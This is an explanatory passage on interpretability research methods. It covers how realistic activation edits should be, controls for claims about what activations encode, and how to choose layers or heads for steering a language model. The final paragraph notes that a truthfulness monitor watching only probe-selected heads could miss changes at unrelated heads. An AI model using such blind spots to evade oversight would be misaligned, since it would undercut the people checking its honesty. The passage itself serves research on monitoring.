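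The edit should also be realistic in size. Suppose the length of an activation normally varies between 80% and 120% of its average across prompts. For an activation of average length, a scalar of 0.2 stays within that range at β = 1 and β = −1, while a scalar of 3 goes far outside it. Success within the normal range is better evidence of how the model ordinarily works. Failure there is harder to interpret, because the model may spread the information over several layers or tokens.

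Finally, the effect should transfer to new wordings and positions. To support a claim that the selected activations encode specific information, the researcher should also replace them with activations from similar prompts with different content. This control would have exposed a false claim that the neurons tested with Yavuz's questions about capitals encode a particular city.

Researchers may not know what a location computes even if it passes all these tests. To find out, they need to test a more specific prediction, such as Shih and colleagues' prediction of how the next move would change an altered state.

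### Choosing a location for steering

If editing any one of hundreds of heads can make a model more truthful, someone who only wants to control the model can choose the edit with the fewest side effects, even if that head plays no part in truthfulness in the unedited model.

Location can still affect how well an edit works. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, simple edits worked much better at heads selected by probes than at random heads, and Yin and colleagues gained four points on average by choosing locations well, even with trained edits. But testing an edit at different locations is a more direct way to choose one than trying to find where the model stores the behaviour. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing results to choose a layer for each fact.

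Monitoring a model is more demanding than steering it. Wang and Veitch point out that changes at unrelated heads can alter how truthfully a model answers, so a monitor that checks only the heads selected by probes could miss those changes.
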